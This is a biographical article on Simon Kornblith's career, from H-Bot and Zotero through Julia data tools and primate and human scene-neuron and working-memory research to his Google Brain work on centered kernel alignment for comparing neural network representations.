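# Simon Kornblith: from primate neuroscience to Google Brain and Anthropic

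## Career outline and early software work

Simon Kornblith is a machine learning researcher who trained as a neuroscientist. Since September 2023 he has worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude. Before that he spent six years at Google, where he compared artificial neural networks with one another and worked on training them without labelled data. Earlier, at Caltech and MIT, he studied neurons in human and monkey brains. He was a programmer before he became a scientist, and he kept writing software for other researchers through most of his student years.

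Kornblith, in his *Curriculum Vitae*, gives these dates:

| Dates | Institution | Degree or position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 – Feb. 2017 | George Mason University, Center for History and New Media | Senior developer, Zotero |
| 2006 – 2010 | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | B.S. in engineering and applied science (computation and neural systems) and in history and philosophy of science |
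| 2010 – 2017 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Ph.D. in brain and cognitive sciences |
| July 2017 – July 2018 | Google | Google Brain resident |
| July 2018 – May 2021 | Google Research, Brain team | Research scientist |
| May 2021 – May 2023 | Google Research, Brain team | Senior research scientist |
| May 2023 – Sept. 2023 | Google DeepMind | Staff research scientist |
| Sept. 2023 – present | Anthropic | Member of the technical staff |

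Google Brain was Google's deep learning research group, and its residency was a one-year training post open to people from other fields. DeepMind appears in the list in 2023 because Google had just merged Brain with DeepMind, its London laboratory.

The word "representation" appears in the titles of many of his machine learning papers, and neuroscientists use it too. A representation is the pattern of activity, in neurons or in the units of an artificial network, with which a system responds to an input. If an experimenter shows a monkey a photograph of a kitchen and counts the spikes that each of 100 neurons fires in the next half second, the resulting list of 100 numbers is a partial record of how the monkey's brain represents the kitchen. Each unit in an artificial network computes a number from the numbers it receives, so reading 100 units as the network processes the same photograph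 also produces a list of 100 numbers. For both kinds of list, researchers can test whether two kitchens produce similar lists and a face a different one, and whether the list alone is enough to work out what was in the photograph. These shared methods don't imply that brains and networks work alike inside. The measurements also differ, because the experimenter has a noisy sample from a tiny fraction of the monkey's neurons, while a programmer can read every unit of a network exactly.

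### H-Bot

In high school, Kornblith worked on H-Bot, a program that answered historical questions by searching the web. The historian Daniel Cohen began developing it at the Center for History and New Media in spring 2004. In *Web of lies*, Cohen and Rosenzweig (2005) credited the main programming to "a history professor and a (very talented) high-school student, Simon Kornblith".

H-Bot offered a way to test an argument by Cohen and his colleague Roy Rosenzweig. Many historians distrusted the web because so many of its pages contain mistakes. Cohen and Rosenzweig replied that the web could still be right in the aggregate, since errors vary while correct statements agree.

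Their worked example is the question "When did Monet move to Giverny?" The program searches Google for the words "Monet", "moved" and "Giverny", which matched about 6,200 pages in April 2005. It combines the text of the highest-ranked pages, ignoring which page each word came from. It then splits the text into single words, keeps those that look like years (positive numbers of three or four digits) and looks for the one that stands out. The years 1840 and 1926 occur often because most biographical pages give Monet's birth and death, but 1883, the correct answer, occurs most often.

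Some of the pages were wrong, including some that a historian would not have suspected. The twelfth page H-Bot scanned, from the Art Institute of Chicago, dated Monet's move to almost twenty years after he left Argenteuil in 1874, or the early 1890s. A lifestyle and dating site for people over fifty had the correct year. So did more than 95 percent of the pages, so the Art Institute's error did not affect the result of the count.

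Cohen and Rosenzweig then tested H-Bot against a printed encyclopedia, *The Reader's Companion to American History* (1991). They took the first two biographies under every letter except X, which had none, and asked H-Bot for the birth year of the first person and the death year of the second. Its answers matched the book on 48 of the 50 questions.

One of the two mismatches was the abolitionist David Walker, who died in 1830. H-Bot gave no answer because the top search results also included pages about an astronaut, a web designer and several computer scientists of the same name. The other was Alexander Hamilton's year of birth, which the encyclopedia gave as 1755 and H-Bot as 1757. Both years appeared often in the web pages, with 1757 slightly more common among the best-ranked ones. Historians had also been moving towards 1757, and Forrest McDonald had written in *American National Biography*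 that the evidence favoured it. Cohen and Rosenzweig therefore counted this mismatch in the program's favour.

That seems fair, though these were about the easiest possible questions, since nearly every page about a famous person gives the birth and death years. For a harder test, the two historians drew 100 events between 1670 and 1970 from *The Timetables of History*, a popular chronology. H-Bot gave the book's year for 74 of them and came within two years on another nine. Most of the serious failures again involved shared names, such as the several rulers called Frederick III. The book also had mistakes in at least four of the 100 entries. For example, it listed one Frederick III as crowned king of Prussia in 1688, but he became king in 1701, the year H-Bot gave.

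The deeper weakness is that counting measures how much people agree on an answer, whether or not it is true. Asked when aliens landed at Roswell, H-Bot answered 1947. It was also sensitive to wording. It could date Seabiscuit's defeat of War Admiral but not War Admiral's loss to Seabiscuit, because people writing about the race had used only the first phrasing.

Another version of H-Bot took multiple-choice tests using slightly more refined statistics. One question showed a photograph of an astronaut and asked what he was exploring. H-Bot could not process the picture, so it used only the words. "Astronaut" appeared with "moon" on 11,876 pages and with "sun" on 11,340, but "sun" appeared on about 75 million pages overall and "moon" on only about 20 million. "Astronaut" was therefore roughly four times as common on moon pages as on sun pages, and H-Bot chose the moon. With this method it got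 27 of 33 questions right on a national history test for American fourth graders. It did badly on negative questions ("which one of these is not true") because it could only look for words that go together.

### Zotero

Kornblith's longest software job was on Zotero, a free reference manager from the same center. A reference manager stores the details of the books and articles a scholar has read and formats them as citations and bibliographies in the style a journal requires. Entering those details is tedious. Library catalogues, newspapers and journal publishers all show author, title and date, but each uses a different layout designed for human readers.

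Zotero handles this with small scripts called translators, most of them written for one website or family of websites. Each translator includes a pattern for the web addresses it covers. When a user opens a page with a matching address, one function in the script identifies the kind of item the page describes, such as a book or a journal article, and Zotero shows a matching icon in the browser. If the user clicks the icon, a second function collects the details, either from the page itself or by downloading a citation record that the site offers in a standard format. It then fills in Zotero's fields, so the user gets a complete reference without typing anything.

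This is close to the opposite of H-Bot's approach, which ignored page layout and relied on having a great many pages. A translator works from a single page and relies on each item being in a known place, so it needs upkeep because a site redesign can break it. Outsiders do much of this work, and Zotero thanks five community contributors by name for their work on translators.

Kornblith's CV lists him as senior developer from June 2005 to February 2017, while Zotero's credits give 2006 to 2016, and the center's staff page for him on RRCHNM20 says he was programming there from 2001. By any of these dates, the work overlapped with his whole undergraduate degree and nearly all of his doctorate. RRCHNM20 describes him as one of Zotero's lead developers, and the credits list more than twenty former staff members in addition to the current team.

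### Tools for Julia

The third body of software came out of the laboratory. A neuroscientist recording from 96 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second at two bytes a sample, collects about 20 gigabytes of data an hour. The experimenter has to store and filter the recordings, find the spikes and fit statistical models to the result, usually with code written for that one experiment. Many laboratories did this in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, and kept their data in its .mat files.

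Julia is a free language for the same sort of work. Its designers wanted programs as easy to write as MATLAB's but closer to C in speed. In its first years it lacked many of the tools a laboratory needs. *Julia* (2012) reports a little over 50 contributors, none of whom, apart from the core developers, had known the language for more than six months. A statistics library and two plotting packages were still being developed. *Julia* (2014) reports users in engineering, finance, biotechnology and the social sciences. Someone who wanted to analyse recordings in Julia in those years often had to write the missing tools first.

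Kornblith was the main author of the code that reads version 5, 6 and 7 files in MAT.jl, a package for opening MATLAB files in Julia, according to its credits on GitHub. Tim Holy, another Julia developer, was the main author of the part for the newest version, 7.3, and Victor Saase of the part for version 4. Versions 5, 6 and 7 use MATLAB's own binary format. Each file has a short header followed by one block per variable, and each block opens with a tag that gives the type of data and its length in bytes. The reader follows the tags, decompresses blocks where necessary and rebuilds each variable as a Julia object. Without such a reader, a laboratory that switched from MATLAB to Julia would have had to convert its old recordings or abandon them.

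Version 7.3 files are different because they use HDF5, a general format for scientific data that programs in many languages can read. Kornblith also helped write Julia's HDF5 package. The credits of *HDF5 interface for the Julia language* list Holy and Kornblith as the package's co-maintainers and primary authors, though Konrad Hinsen started it.

He wrote statistical software too. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, links his name in the MAT.jl credits to the GitHub account "simonster", and that account hosts LARS.jl, a package for fitting the lasso. The lasso is a form of regression for cases with many possible predictors, such as the activity of hundreds of neurons, of which perhaps only a few matter. It chooses the weights β that minimise

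½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the outcome on trial i and xᵢ the list of predictors on that trial. The first term penalises errors of prediction and the second penalises large weights. As λ grows, more of the weights become exactly zero, and the corresponding predictors drop out of the model.

The right λ is not known in advance, so an analyst wants the solutions for every value. Least angle regression, the method that LARS.jl implements, computes them in one pass. It starts with every weight at zero and raises the weight of the predictor that correlates best with the outcome. When a second predictor correlates equally well with the remaining error, the two weights change together until a third predictor matches them, and the process repeats. For the lasso, a predictor is also removed from the active set, the group whose weights are changing, if its weight returns to zero. The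 weights change linearly between these events, so the method only has to compute them at each event.

LARS.jl covers only ordinary linear models. A related package, Lasso.jl, also handles generalized linear models, which suit outcomes such as spike counts. JuliaStats, a group that maintains statistics packages, hosts Lasso.jl. The package's to-do list in Ecosyste.ms' *Lasso/Elastic Net linear and generalized linear models* includes "Maybe integrate LARS.jl". Kornblith also took part in discussions of signal processing in Julia, including a July 2014 thread in the group *julia dsp* about a package that gave Julia access to Intel's signal-processing library.

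JLD2 is probably his as well, though the evidence is circumstantial. Sample output in the package's documentation, JuliaHub's *Julia Data Format*, shows a file saved in a home folder named "simon", and JLD2 follows on from JLD, a format built on the HDF5 package that he maintained with Holy. Both save Julia variables to disk with their types, so a user gets back the same objects instead of bare arrays of numbers. JLD calls the HDF5 library, which is written in C, and on Windows a wrongly compiled copy of that library would crash Julia. JLD2 uses only Julia code and writes a subset of the HDF5 format directly. According to JuliaHub, it is typically faster than JLD, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Recent HDF5 software should be able to open JLD2 files, but JLD2 will probably fail on files made by other HDF5 programs.

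JLD2 later went some years without development. In *A future for JLD2?*, Jonas Isensee asked on the Julia forum for help reviving it, praising its speed and its ability to store custom data structures. Other users agreed, and one liked that JLD2 could still recover data after a type's definition had changed, which happens often in research code. By October 2020 it had new maintainers, according to a participant in *Recommended serialization interface in Oct 2020* (2020). For a while, the notes in JuliaHub's *JLD2* still advised anyone with a low tolerance for data loss to use the older JLD. The package is now widely used. A download counter for *JLD2* shows 97,840 downloads in 30 days, and the packages that depend on it include Oceananigans, which simulates ocean currents.

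## Neuroscience at Caltech and MIT, 2007–2017

Kornblith began laboratory work in June 2007, after his first year as an undergraduate, in Christof Koch's neuroscience group at Caltech. According to his CV, he moved to Doris Tsao's laboratory, also at Caltech, in September 2009 and joined Earl Miller's at MIT in March 2011. With Koch he studied recordings from human patients, and with Tsao and Miller he recorded from monkeys.

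These groups used methods that differ mainly in how many neurons they measure at once. Functional MRI (fMRI) infers neural activity from changes in blood oxygen. It can cover the whole brain, but each voxel, the smallest volume it measures, usually spans several cubic millimetres of cortex and contains a great many neurons. Single-unit recording uses a fine electrode to measure the electrical spikes of one neuron. The same electrode also picks up the local field potential, a slower signal that many neurons near its tip produce together. Spikes are a neuron's output, while the local field potential mostly reflects input to the area and processing within it.

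### Scene neurons in epilepsy patients

Some people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs are candidates for surgery. To find where the seizures start, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and monitor the patient in hospital. Itzhak Fried, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, Los Angeles, used electrodes whose bundle of fine wires at the tip can record single neurons while a consenting patient looks at pictures. Kornblith is an author of four papers on such recordings, including one from 2008 on how quickly neurons in different brain areas respond and one from 2011 on how neurons in the right amygdala respond to animals.

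The other two appeared in 2017. One of them, *Scene-selective coding by single neurons in the human parahippocampal cortex* (Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues, 2017), used data from 24 patients. Florian Mormann, an epilepsy researcher at the University of Bonn, and Kornblith were joint first authors and analysed the data, and Fried performed all the operations.

The parahippocampal cortex lies on the underside of the temporal lobe, next to the hippocampus. Earlier fMRI studies had found that part of it, the parahippocampal place area, is more active when people look at scenes than at faces or single objects. People with damage there have trouble finding their way around unfamiliar places. The scans could not show what individual neurons were doing. Each neuron might respond to only one or a few scenes, with the scanner picking up the combined activity of many such neurons. Each might instead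 respond to a wide range of scenes, or to simple visual features that are more common in scenes but also appear elsewhere.

In 67 sessions, patients sat in bed with a laptop and saw a median of 100 pictures, six times each, for one second per showing. About three quarters of the pictures showed people, 13 percent landscapes and 9 percent animals. After each one, the patient pressed a key to say whether it contained a face, which kept their attention on the screen. The wires picked up 1,998 units, 630 of them in the parahippocampal cortex and the rest in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, two nearby regions involved in memory. A third of the units were single neurons, and the rest were multi-units, which combine the spikes of several neurons.

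A picture counted as a scene if it had cues useful for navigation, such as room corners or a horizon. Kornblith and three people unconnected with the study sorted the pictures without knowing how the neurons had responded, and at least three of the four agreed on 94 percent of them. Of the 630 parahippocampal units, 119 (19 percent) fired at clearly different rates for scenes and non-scenes. At the paper's statistical threshold, chance alone would produce about six such units.

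Parahippocampal units also responded broadly. Of the 176 that responded to at least one scene, 49 responded to a quarter or more of the scenes they were tested on. In the hippocampus, 14 percent of units responded to at least one scene, but only one responded to a quarter or more. Whether the patients had seen a place before made no detectable difference to how likely the units were to respond to it.

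The neurons could still have been responding to simple visual features. To test this, Mormann and colleagues ran the pictures through HMAX, a computer model of early visual processing, and trained a classifier to tell scenes from non-scenes using only the model's output. The classifier agreed with the human labels for 89 percent of the pictures. Neurons driven by simple features should fire more strongly to non-scenes that the classifier mistook for scenes than to scenes that it missed, but the recorded neurons did the opposite. Simple features may still play some part, since the scenes that the classifier recognised drew slightly stronger responses than those it missed. The HMAX output used here also represents only the first stage of visual cortex, so the test can't rule out more complex features such as texture.

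The local field potentials help connect the neurons with the scans. The potential differed between scenes and non-scenes at 130 of 472 wires. On average, the difference appeared 153 milliseconds after the picture did, while the neurons that responded to scenes began firing at about 300 milliseconds. This order is expected if the potential reflects input and the spikes reflect output. Of the 119 scene-selective units, 61 percent were on wires with a scene-selective potential, compared with the 28 percent expected by chance. The scene-selective neurons therefore sit close together, which makes them easier to detect with a method as coarse as fMRI.

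The study did not establish what in a scene drives these neurons. Pictures with more depth evoked stronger responses, but the average correlation was only 0.06. The analysis was retrospective, and no patient saw the same place from several viewpoints, so the study could not show whether a neuron responds to a place or to a particular view of it.

### The lateral place patch

In monkeys, an experimenter can choose where to put the electrode and design the pictures around a question, as Kornblith had already done in Tsao's laboratory. In *A Network for Scene Processing in the Macaque Temporal Lobe* (2013), Kornblith, Cheng and colleagues first used fMRI to look for a region that responds more to scenes than to other images. They found one in the occipitotemporal sulcus, a groove on the underside of the brain, and named it the lateral place patch (LPP).

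They then recorded from single neurons in the patch. A region can be scene-selective in a scan even if each of its neurons is only slightly biased towards scenes, because the scanner combines the activity of thousands of neurons. They found a large concentration of individually scene-selective neurons in LPP. Mormann and colleagues later compared neurons they had recorded in humans with those in macaque scene areas, where single neurons also respond to many different scenes.

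Photographs of rooms and faces differ in geometry, surfaces and contents all at once. To find out which of these affected the neurons' firing, the experimenters next used pictures of rooms in which they varied the spatial layout, textures and objects. The firing of LPP neurons depended on spatial and nonspatial factors together, whereas a neuron that encoded only layout would have fired at the same rate when only the wallpaper changed. Individual LPP neurons coded particular parts of a scene.

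That result makes it hard to see LPP as a region that extracts the shape of the surrounding space and discards the rest. The human neurons may well have the same mixed selectivity, even though the presence of spatial layout was the main factor in the human data. The human study compared photographs with and without layout, which also differ in texture and content, and only the room pictures could separate these factors.

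Finally, the group traced the patch's connections by microstimulation. They passed a small current through an electrode while the animal was in the scanner, making nearby neurons fire, and the scan showed which other regions became active as a result. Stimulating LPP revealed connections with V4V and DP, two areas at earlier stages of visual processing, and with another scene-selective region in the parahippocampal gyrus, the medial place patch (MPP). Researchers studying colour vision later used the same method. *The representation of colored objects in macaque color patches* describes stimulating one colour-selective patch in a monkey and finding another that the ordinary scan of that animal had missed.

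A separate question was whether LPP has a human counterpart. Nasr, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Scene-selective cortical regions in human and nonhuman primates*, had scanned humans and macaques viewing the same pictures and proposed macaque counterparts of all three scene regions then known in humans, including the parahippocampal place area. By location alone, MPP looks like a better match for the human place area than LPP. A later review, *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information in the Primate Medial Temporal Lobe*, places MPP in the posterior parahippocampal cortex and LPP outside it, in a neighbouring visual area called TEOv.

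Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *Retinotopic Organization of Scene Areas in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, argued for LPP by mapping how it represents the visual field. Four monkeys looked at a fixed point while a flickering checkered wedge swept around it once every 40 seconds. A patch of cortex responds when the wedge crosses the part of the visual field it represents, so the timing of the response shows which part that is. Arcaro and Livingstone found two adjoining, mirror-image maps at the location of LPP. Both covered mainly the outer part of the opposite half of the visual field, and both responded more to scenes than to faces, bodies or objects. Two maps in the human place area, PHC1 and PHC2, have a matching arrangement. Arcaro and Livingstone concluded that LPP is the monkey homologue of the human place area, meaning that both descend from the same region in a common ancestor.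 Four animals is a small sample, but all of them showed the preference for scenes.

The human place area may itself consist of two regions. In *Two Distinct Scene-Processing Networks Connecting Vision and Memory*, Baldassano, Esteva and colleagues (2016) found that its posterior part contains visual field maps and has little coupling to the hippocampus at rest, while its anterior part belongs to a network connected to the hippocampus. LPP, with its two maps, would then correspond more naturally to the posterior part. The study was in humans, so it does not test whether MPP corresponds to the anterior part.

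Finer scans have since shown a larger network. *Submillimeter fMRI reveals an extensive, fine-grained and functionally-relevant scene-processing network* (2022) used voxels of 0.22 cubic millimetres and reported eleven scene-selective patches across all the lobes of the brain, where earlier studies had found three to five. Another five patches were scene-selective only for places the monkeys knew. The findings about LPP's neurons don't depend on the size of the network, but the connections traced in 2013 now look like part of a much larger system.

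### Remembering coloured squares

At MIT, Kornblith moved from studying how the brain represents what is in view to studying how it remembers what has just disappeared. Miller's laboratory studies working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind for seconds. People can hold about three or four items, and their performance drops sharply beyond that, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' announcement of his thesis defence in April 2017.

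In his thesis, *Spiking and oscillatory correlates of visual short-term memory for multiple items*, Kornblith (2017) used a change-localization task to look for the neural basis of this limit. A monkey sees several coloured squares, which vanish and return after a short delay with one in a new colour. The monkey has to look at the square that changed. Since it can't know in advance which square will change, it does best by remembering them all.

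*Intrinsic neuronal dynamics predict distinct functional roles during working memory* uses MIT recordings from a task of this design and describes the task in more detail. Two adult rhesus monkeys saw two to five squares for 800 milliseconds, followed by a delay of 800 to 1,000 milliseconds. Each square appeared in one of six positions, and each position had two possible colours. The electrodes recorded 584 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, 325 in the frontal eye fields and 284 in the lateral intraparietal area. The prefrontal cortex has a large role in planning and control, and the other two areas help to direct attention and eye movements.

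Kornblith, Buschman and Miller (2016), in *Stimulus load and oscillatory activity in higher cortex*, examined the local field potentials in these three areas. A local field potential rises and falls at many speeds at once, and its power at a given frequency is the strength of the rhythm at that speed. The visual field matters here too, because each half of the brain mainly handles the opposite, or contralateral, half of the view. The monkeys' performance suggested that they processed the squares on the left and on the right independently. Adding squares affected the signal as follows:

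| Signal | While the squares were visible | During the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Power at 50–100 Hz | Rose with the number of contralateral squares | No effect of number |
| Power at 8–50 Hz | Fell with the total number on both sides | Rose with the number of contralateral squares |
| Synchrony at 16–30 Hz (the beta band) | Rose with number | Fell with number |

In the beta band, synchrony, the degree to which rhythms at different recording sites keep in step, moved in the opposite direction to power, so stronger rhythms were less coordinated. The effects on fast rhythms during viewing and on slow rhythms during the delay were larger when the neural activity also signalled where the squares were. This links the effects to the contents of the display and makes general effort or arousal a less likely explanation.

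Kornblith, Buschman and Miller thought the pattern suggested that fast rhythms play a role in bottom-up processing, in which signals from the eyes drive the cortex, and slow rhythms in top-down processing, in which the brain's own goals and memories drive it. The timing fits this interpretation, since the fast rhythms tracked the squares while they were on the screen and the slow rhythms tracked them after they disappeared. But the evidence is a correlation, and other interpretations are possible. The abstract of the finished thesis describes the same results in terms of changing and maintaining cognitive state.

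Later work in Miller's group examined what happens at the limit of working memory. Dimitris Pinotsis, Timothy Buschman and Miller analyzed in statistical detail recordings from monkeys playing a simple memory game. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Heavy working memory load may sink brainwave synch* describes a breakdown of synchrony between brain regions when the monkeys had too much to remember.

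The thesis also compared spikes in the prefrontal and parietal areas with those in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the late stage of object recognition where Tsao's group had found LPP. The monkeys had to remember colours, which IT neurons mostly reflected, but neurons in the prefrontal and parietal areas mostly reflected the positions of the squares.

Kornblith measured how much of the variation in a neuron's firing rate the squares' colours could explain. If a region could represent every square without loss, its total colour information should grow as squares are added. The total grew in the prefrontal cortex but stayed the same or fell in IT, so each extra square left less information in IT, on average, about each of the others. On this measure IT was more strongly capacity-limited than the prefrontal cortex. This is a little surprising, because one might expect the bottleneck to lie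 downstream of the visual areas, in the regions that control memory. One weakness of the comparison is that the prefrontal neurons, where the total grew, carried only a little colour information to begin with.

A common account of working memory is that neurons keep firing to hold an item in mind. Kornblith, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Koch, Fried and Mormann reported persistent activity of this kind in the medial temporal lobe in the other 2017 paper on human subjects. In the monkeys, neurons in all the regions carried only weak colour information during the delay. But when the squares came back, IT activity reflected the difference between the old and new colours, and prefrontal activity reflected the location of the changed square. Both signals were stronger on trials the monkey got right.

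Kornblith suggested that passive processes in IT might contribute to the memory. For example, if neurons that respond to a red square stay slightly less responsive for a second or two, a second red square will evoke a weaker response than a green one. IT's responses would then reflect the change in color even if no neuron fired throughout the delay. The recordings are consistent with such a mechanism but don't identify it, and they can't show that the monkeys relied on it.

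### The review with Tsao

Kornblith returned to the relation between IT and the prefrontal cortex in a review with Tsao, *How thoughts arise from sights* (2017). They argued that neuroscience was rapidly approaching a comprehensive understanding of how the brain recognises objects, but that how it uses that knowledge to plan and act was still comparatively mysterious. To close the gap, researchers would have to work out how visual representations change from IT to the prefrontal cortex, and how the prefrontal representations in turn affect the earlier ones.

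Kornblith and Tsao stressed that the prefrontal cortex seems to represent visual information in much the same way whatever the task, which is perhaps surprising for a region so closely associated with flexible behaviour. The thesis offers some support, since prefrontal neurons mostly carried information about position in a task that depended on colour. But the monkeys answered by looking at a position, so position was also relevant to the task. If the consistency is real, it makes the prefrontal cortex easier to study, because findings about its visual responses in one task should carry over to others. Kornblith and Tsao proposed using what was already known about high-level vision as a starting point for studying cognition, though Kornblith later came to see artificial networks as the better starting point. The review appeared online on 22 September 2017, when Kornblith had been at Google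 for about two months.

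## Google Brain: comparing neural networks and learning without labels

At Google Brain, Kornblith could read the activity of every unit in the networks he studied, but comparing two networks was still hard. Two copies of a network trained on the same images from different random starting weights may end up equally accurate, but unit 12 in one has no special relation to unit 12 in the other. What one unit detects in the first copy may be spread across twenty units in the second, and networks with different designs don't even have the same number of units.

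### Centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which Kornblith wrote with Mohammad Norouzi, Honglak Lee and Geoffrey Hinton, got around this by comparing images instead of units. The method builds a table for each network showing how similar its representations of every pair of images are, then checks whether the two tables agree. Researchers in neuroscience, the field Kornblith trained in, had already used such tables to compare brain areas, individuals and species.

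Let X be a table of one layer's activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for another layer. First subtract each column's average, so that every column sums to zero. The product XXᵀ then contains a similarity score (a dot product) for every pair of images in the first layer, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. To compare the two, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This sum equals ‖YᵀX‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of YᵀX compare every unit in one layer with every unit in the other, so nobody has to decide which unit goes with which. Dividing by the size of each table gives centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1:

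CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

This is the linear version. Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity, or kernel, such as the RBF kernel, which can give more weight to small distances. Statisticians had known the linear version since the 1970s as the RV coefficient, and machine learning researchers had already used CKA to compare kernels.

For example, suppose layer X has two units, whose responses to four images are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The first unit responds differently to images 1 and 2, and the second to images 3 and 4. Layer Y has one unit, with the same responses as X's first, so it doesn't distinguish images 3 and 4. YᵀX is (2, 0), so the numerator of CKA, its squared norm, is 4. XᵀX has 2s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its norm is √8, or about 2.83, and YᵀY is 2. CKA is therefore 4 / (2.83 × 2), or about 0.71.

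Rotating X's features by 45 degrees makes each new unit a mix of the two old ones. The responses become (0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71). Neither unit looks like Y's any more, but the distances between the images stay the same, and CKA is still 0.71. Reordering the units or doubling all the responses wouldn't change CKA either.

But tripling only X's first feature, to (3, −3, 0, 0), raises CKA to 0.99, because the top of the fraction becomes 36 and the bottom about 36.2. X still distinguishes images 3 and 4, but that difference now makes up only a tenth of its variance, so it has little effect on CKA. CKA therefore depends on how strongly a layer expresses each piece of information, but not on how the layer divides information among its units.

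The main older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), also ignores strength. It finds weighted combinations of units in each layer that correlate most closely. In the example, it gives a perfect score before and after the tripling, because X contains everything in Y. Ignoring strength is arguably reasonable, because the next layer of a network could undo any such stretching by adjusting its weights, leaving the output the same.

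Kornblith and colleagues replied with a proof that any measure unaffected by this stretching fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are images. A suitable linear transformation can then turn any full-rank representation into any other, so the measure gives them all the same score. Some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, have layers with more units than there are images in their whole training set. The researchers also argued that a direction's strength matters in practice, because networks learn high-variance directions first, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions.

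### Matching layers

To test the measures, the group trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With a good measure, this should be the layer at the same position.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
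| SVCCA (CCA after dropping low-variance directions) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA (CCA with weighted correlations) | 11.1% |
| CCA | 10.6% |

CCA and SVCCA each come in two versions, and the table shows the better one. The other version of CCA found the right layer only 1.4 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time, so the CCA family did little better than chance on this test.

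The gap was much smaller in a second test, on Transformers (the design behind today's language models) trained to translate English into German. Every measure did reasonably well, and the better version of CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points the group measured in each layer. The layers of these Transformers all have the same width, and the test used 75,804 word pieces, enough to avoid the shortage of examples that hurts CCA. The 2019 results therefore support CKA strongly for convolutional networks but less strongly elsewhere.

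The group also used CKA to detect when extra layers didn't help. A network eight times as deep as the basic one was less accurate (91.3 percent against 93.9), and more than half of its layers had representations much like the last layer's. To check this, the group trained a simple classifier on each layer, and the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations and that networks trained on different image sets have similar early layers.

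### Wide networks, deep networks and a few blue images

Adding units to each layer makes a neural network wider, and adding layers makes it deeper. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) uses CKA to compare the two kinds of network. Thao Nguyen was a resident at Google and Maithra Raghu a researcher there. The three studied ResNets, convolutional networks with skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Computing CKA on a full dataset takes a lot of memory, so they computed its parts on batches of 256 images and averaged them, using an estimator that doesn't depend on batch size.

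In large networks, Kornblith and his coauthors found a long run of consecutive layers with almost identical representations, which they called the block structure. Its appearance depended on the network's size relative to the training data, since narrower networks also developed a block when trained on fewer images. Removing some of the layers in the block had little effect on accuracy. Wide and deep networks had similar representations at the same relative depth outside the block, but representations inside it differed even between networks with the same architecture trained from different random initializations.

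Wide and deep networks also made different mistakes. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, wide networks did slightly better on scenes, and deep networks did slightly better on consumer goods. The differences were statistically significant but only about 0.3 percentage points.

Most of the variance within the block lay along a single direction, the first principal component, which the layers passed along. This puzzled the researchers because the component differed from one training run to the next, which made it look like noise. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the component to a small group of images that produced very strong activity. For one network, these images all had blue backgrounds, and for another that differed only in its random starting weights,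 they had white ones. A plain blue square produced even more activity in the first network than the photographs did.

When they left the top 10 percent of these images out of the comparison, the block vanished in all three networks. In one of them, removing 1 percent was enough. They could also prevent the block from forming, with no loss of accuracy, by penalising any layer whose first component explained more than 20 percent of the variance during training. Randomly changing the colours of the training images weakened the block.

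Kornblith also worked on *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), which compared ResNets with vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from any other. Raghu and colleagues found that representations change much less from layer to layer in the transformers, and that the lowest quarter of a transformer's layers resembles the lower half of a ResNet. They attributed these differences to the transformers' early access to the whole image and to strong skip connections.

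### Criticisms of CKA and its current use

The blue images point to a general weakness of linear CKA, which weights each direction by its variance, so a few extreme images can determine the score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite work by Davari and colleagues showing that CKA is sensitive to shifts in a subset of the data points. Targeted changes can raise or lower the score without altering what the network does. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats the layer-matching test with CKA and a newer measure, latent functional maps, and both recover the order of the layers. But under data shifts that left the classes just as easy to separate, CKA kept falling, while the newer measure dropped at first and then held at about 0.78.

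The other well-known problem is that CKA is biased upward when there are few images and many units. The diagonals of the two similarity tables compare each image with itself, and these perfect matches raise the score even if the layers have nothing in common. For two unrelated random representations with P units each and N images, CKA is roughly P / (P + N + 1), or 0.93 with 720 images and 10,000 units.

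This matters most for brain data, where recordings are expensive and a scan has thousands of voxels. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with human brain recordings, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA barely changed. A debiased version, which leaves out the self-comparisons and corrects for the remaining bias, fell to about zero, as it should. On the unshuffled recordings, it showed a small positive similarity for fMRI and none for magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields.

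An updated version of the 2019 paper had already described the debiased form, but researchers kept publishing results with the biased one. Debiasing doesn't fix the sensitivity to outliers, which must be checked separately, for example by recomputing the score without the most extreme images.

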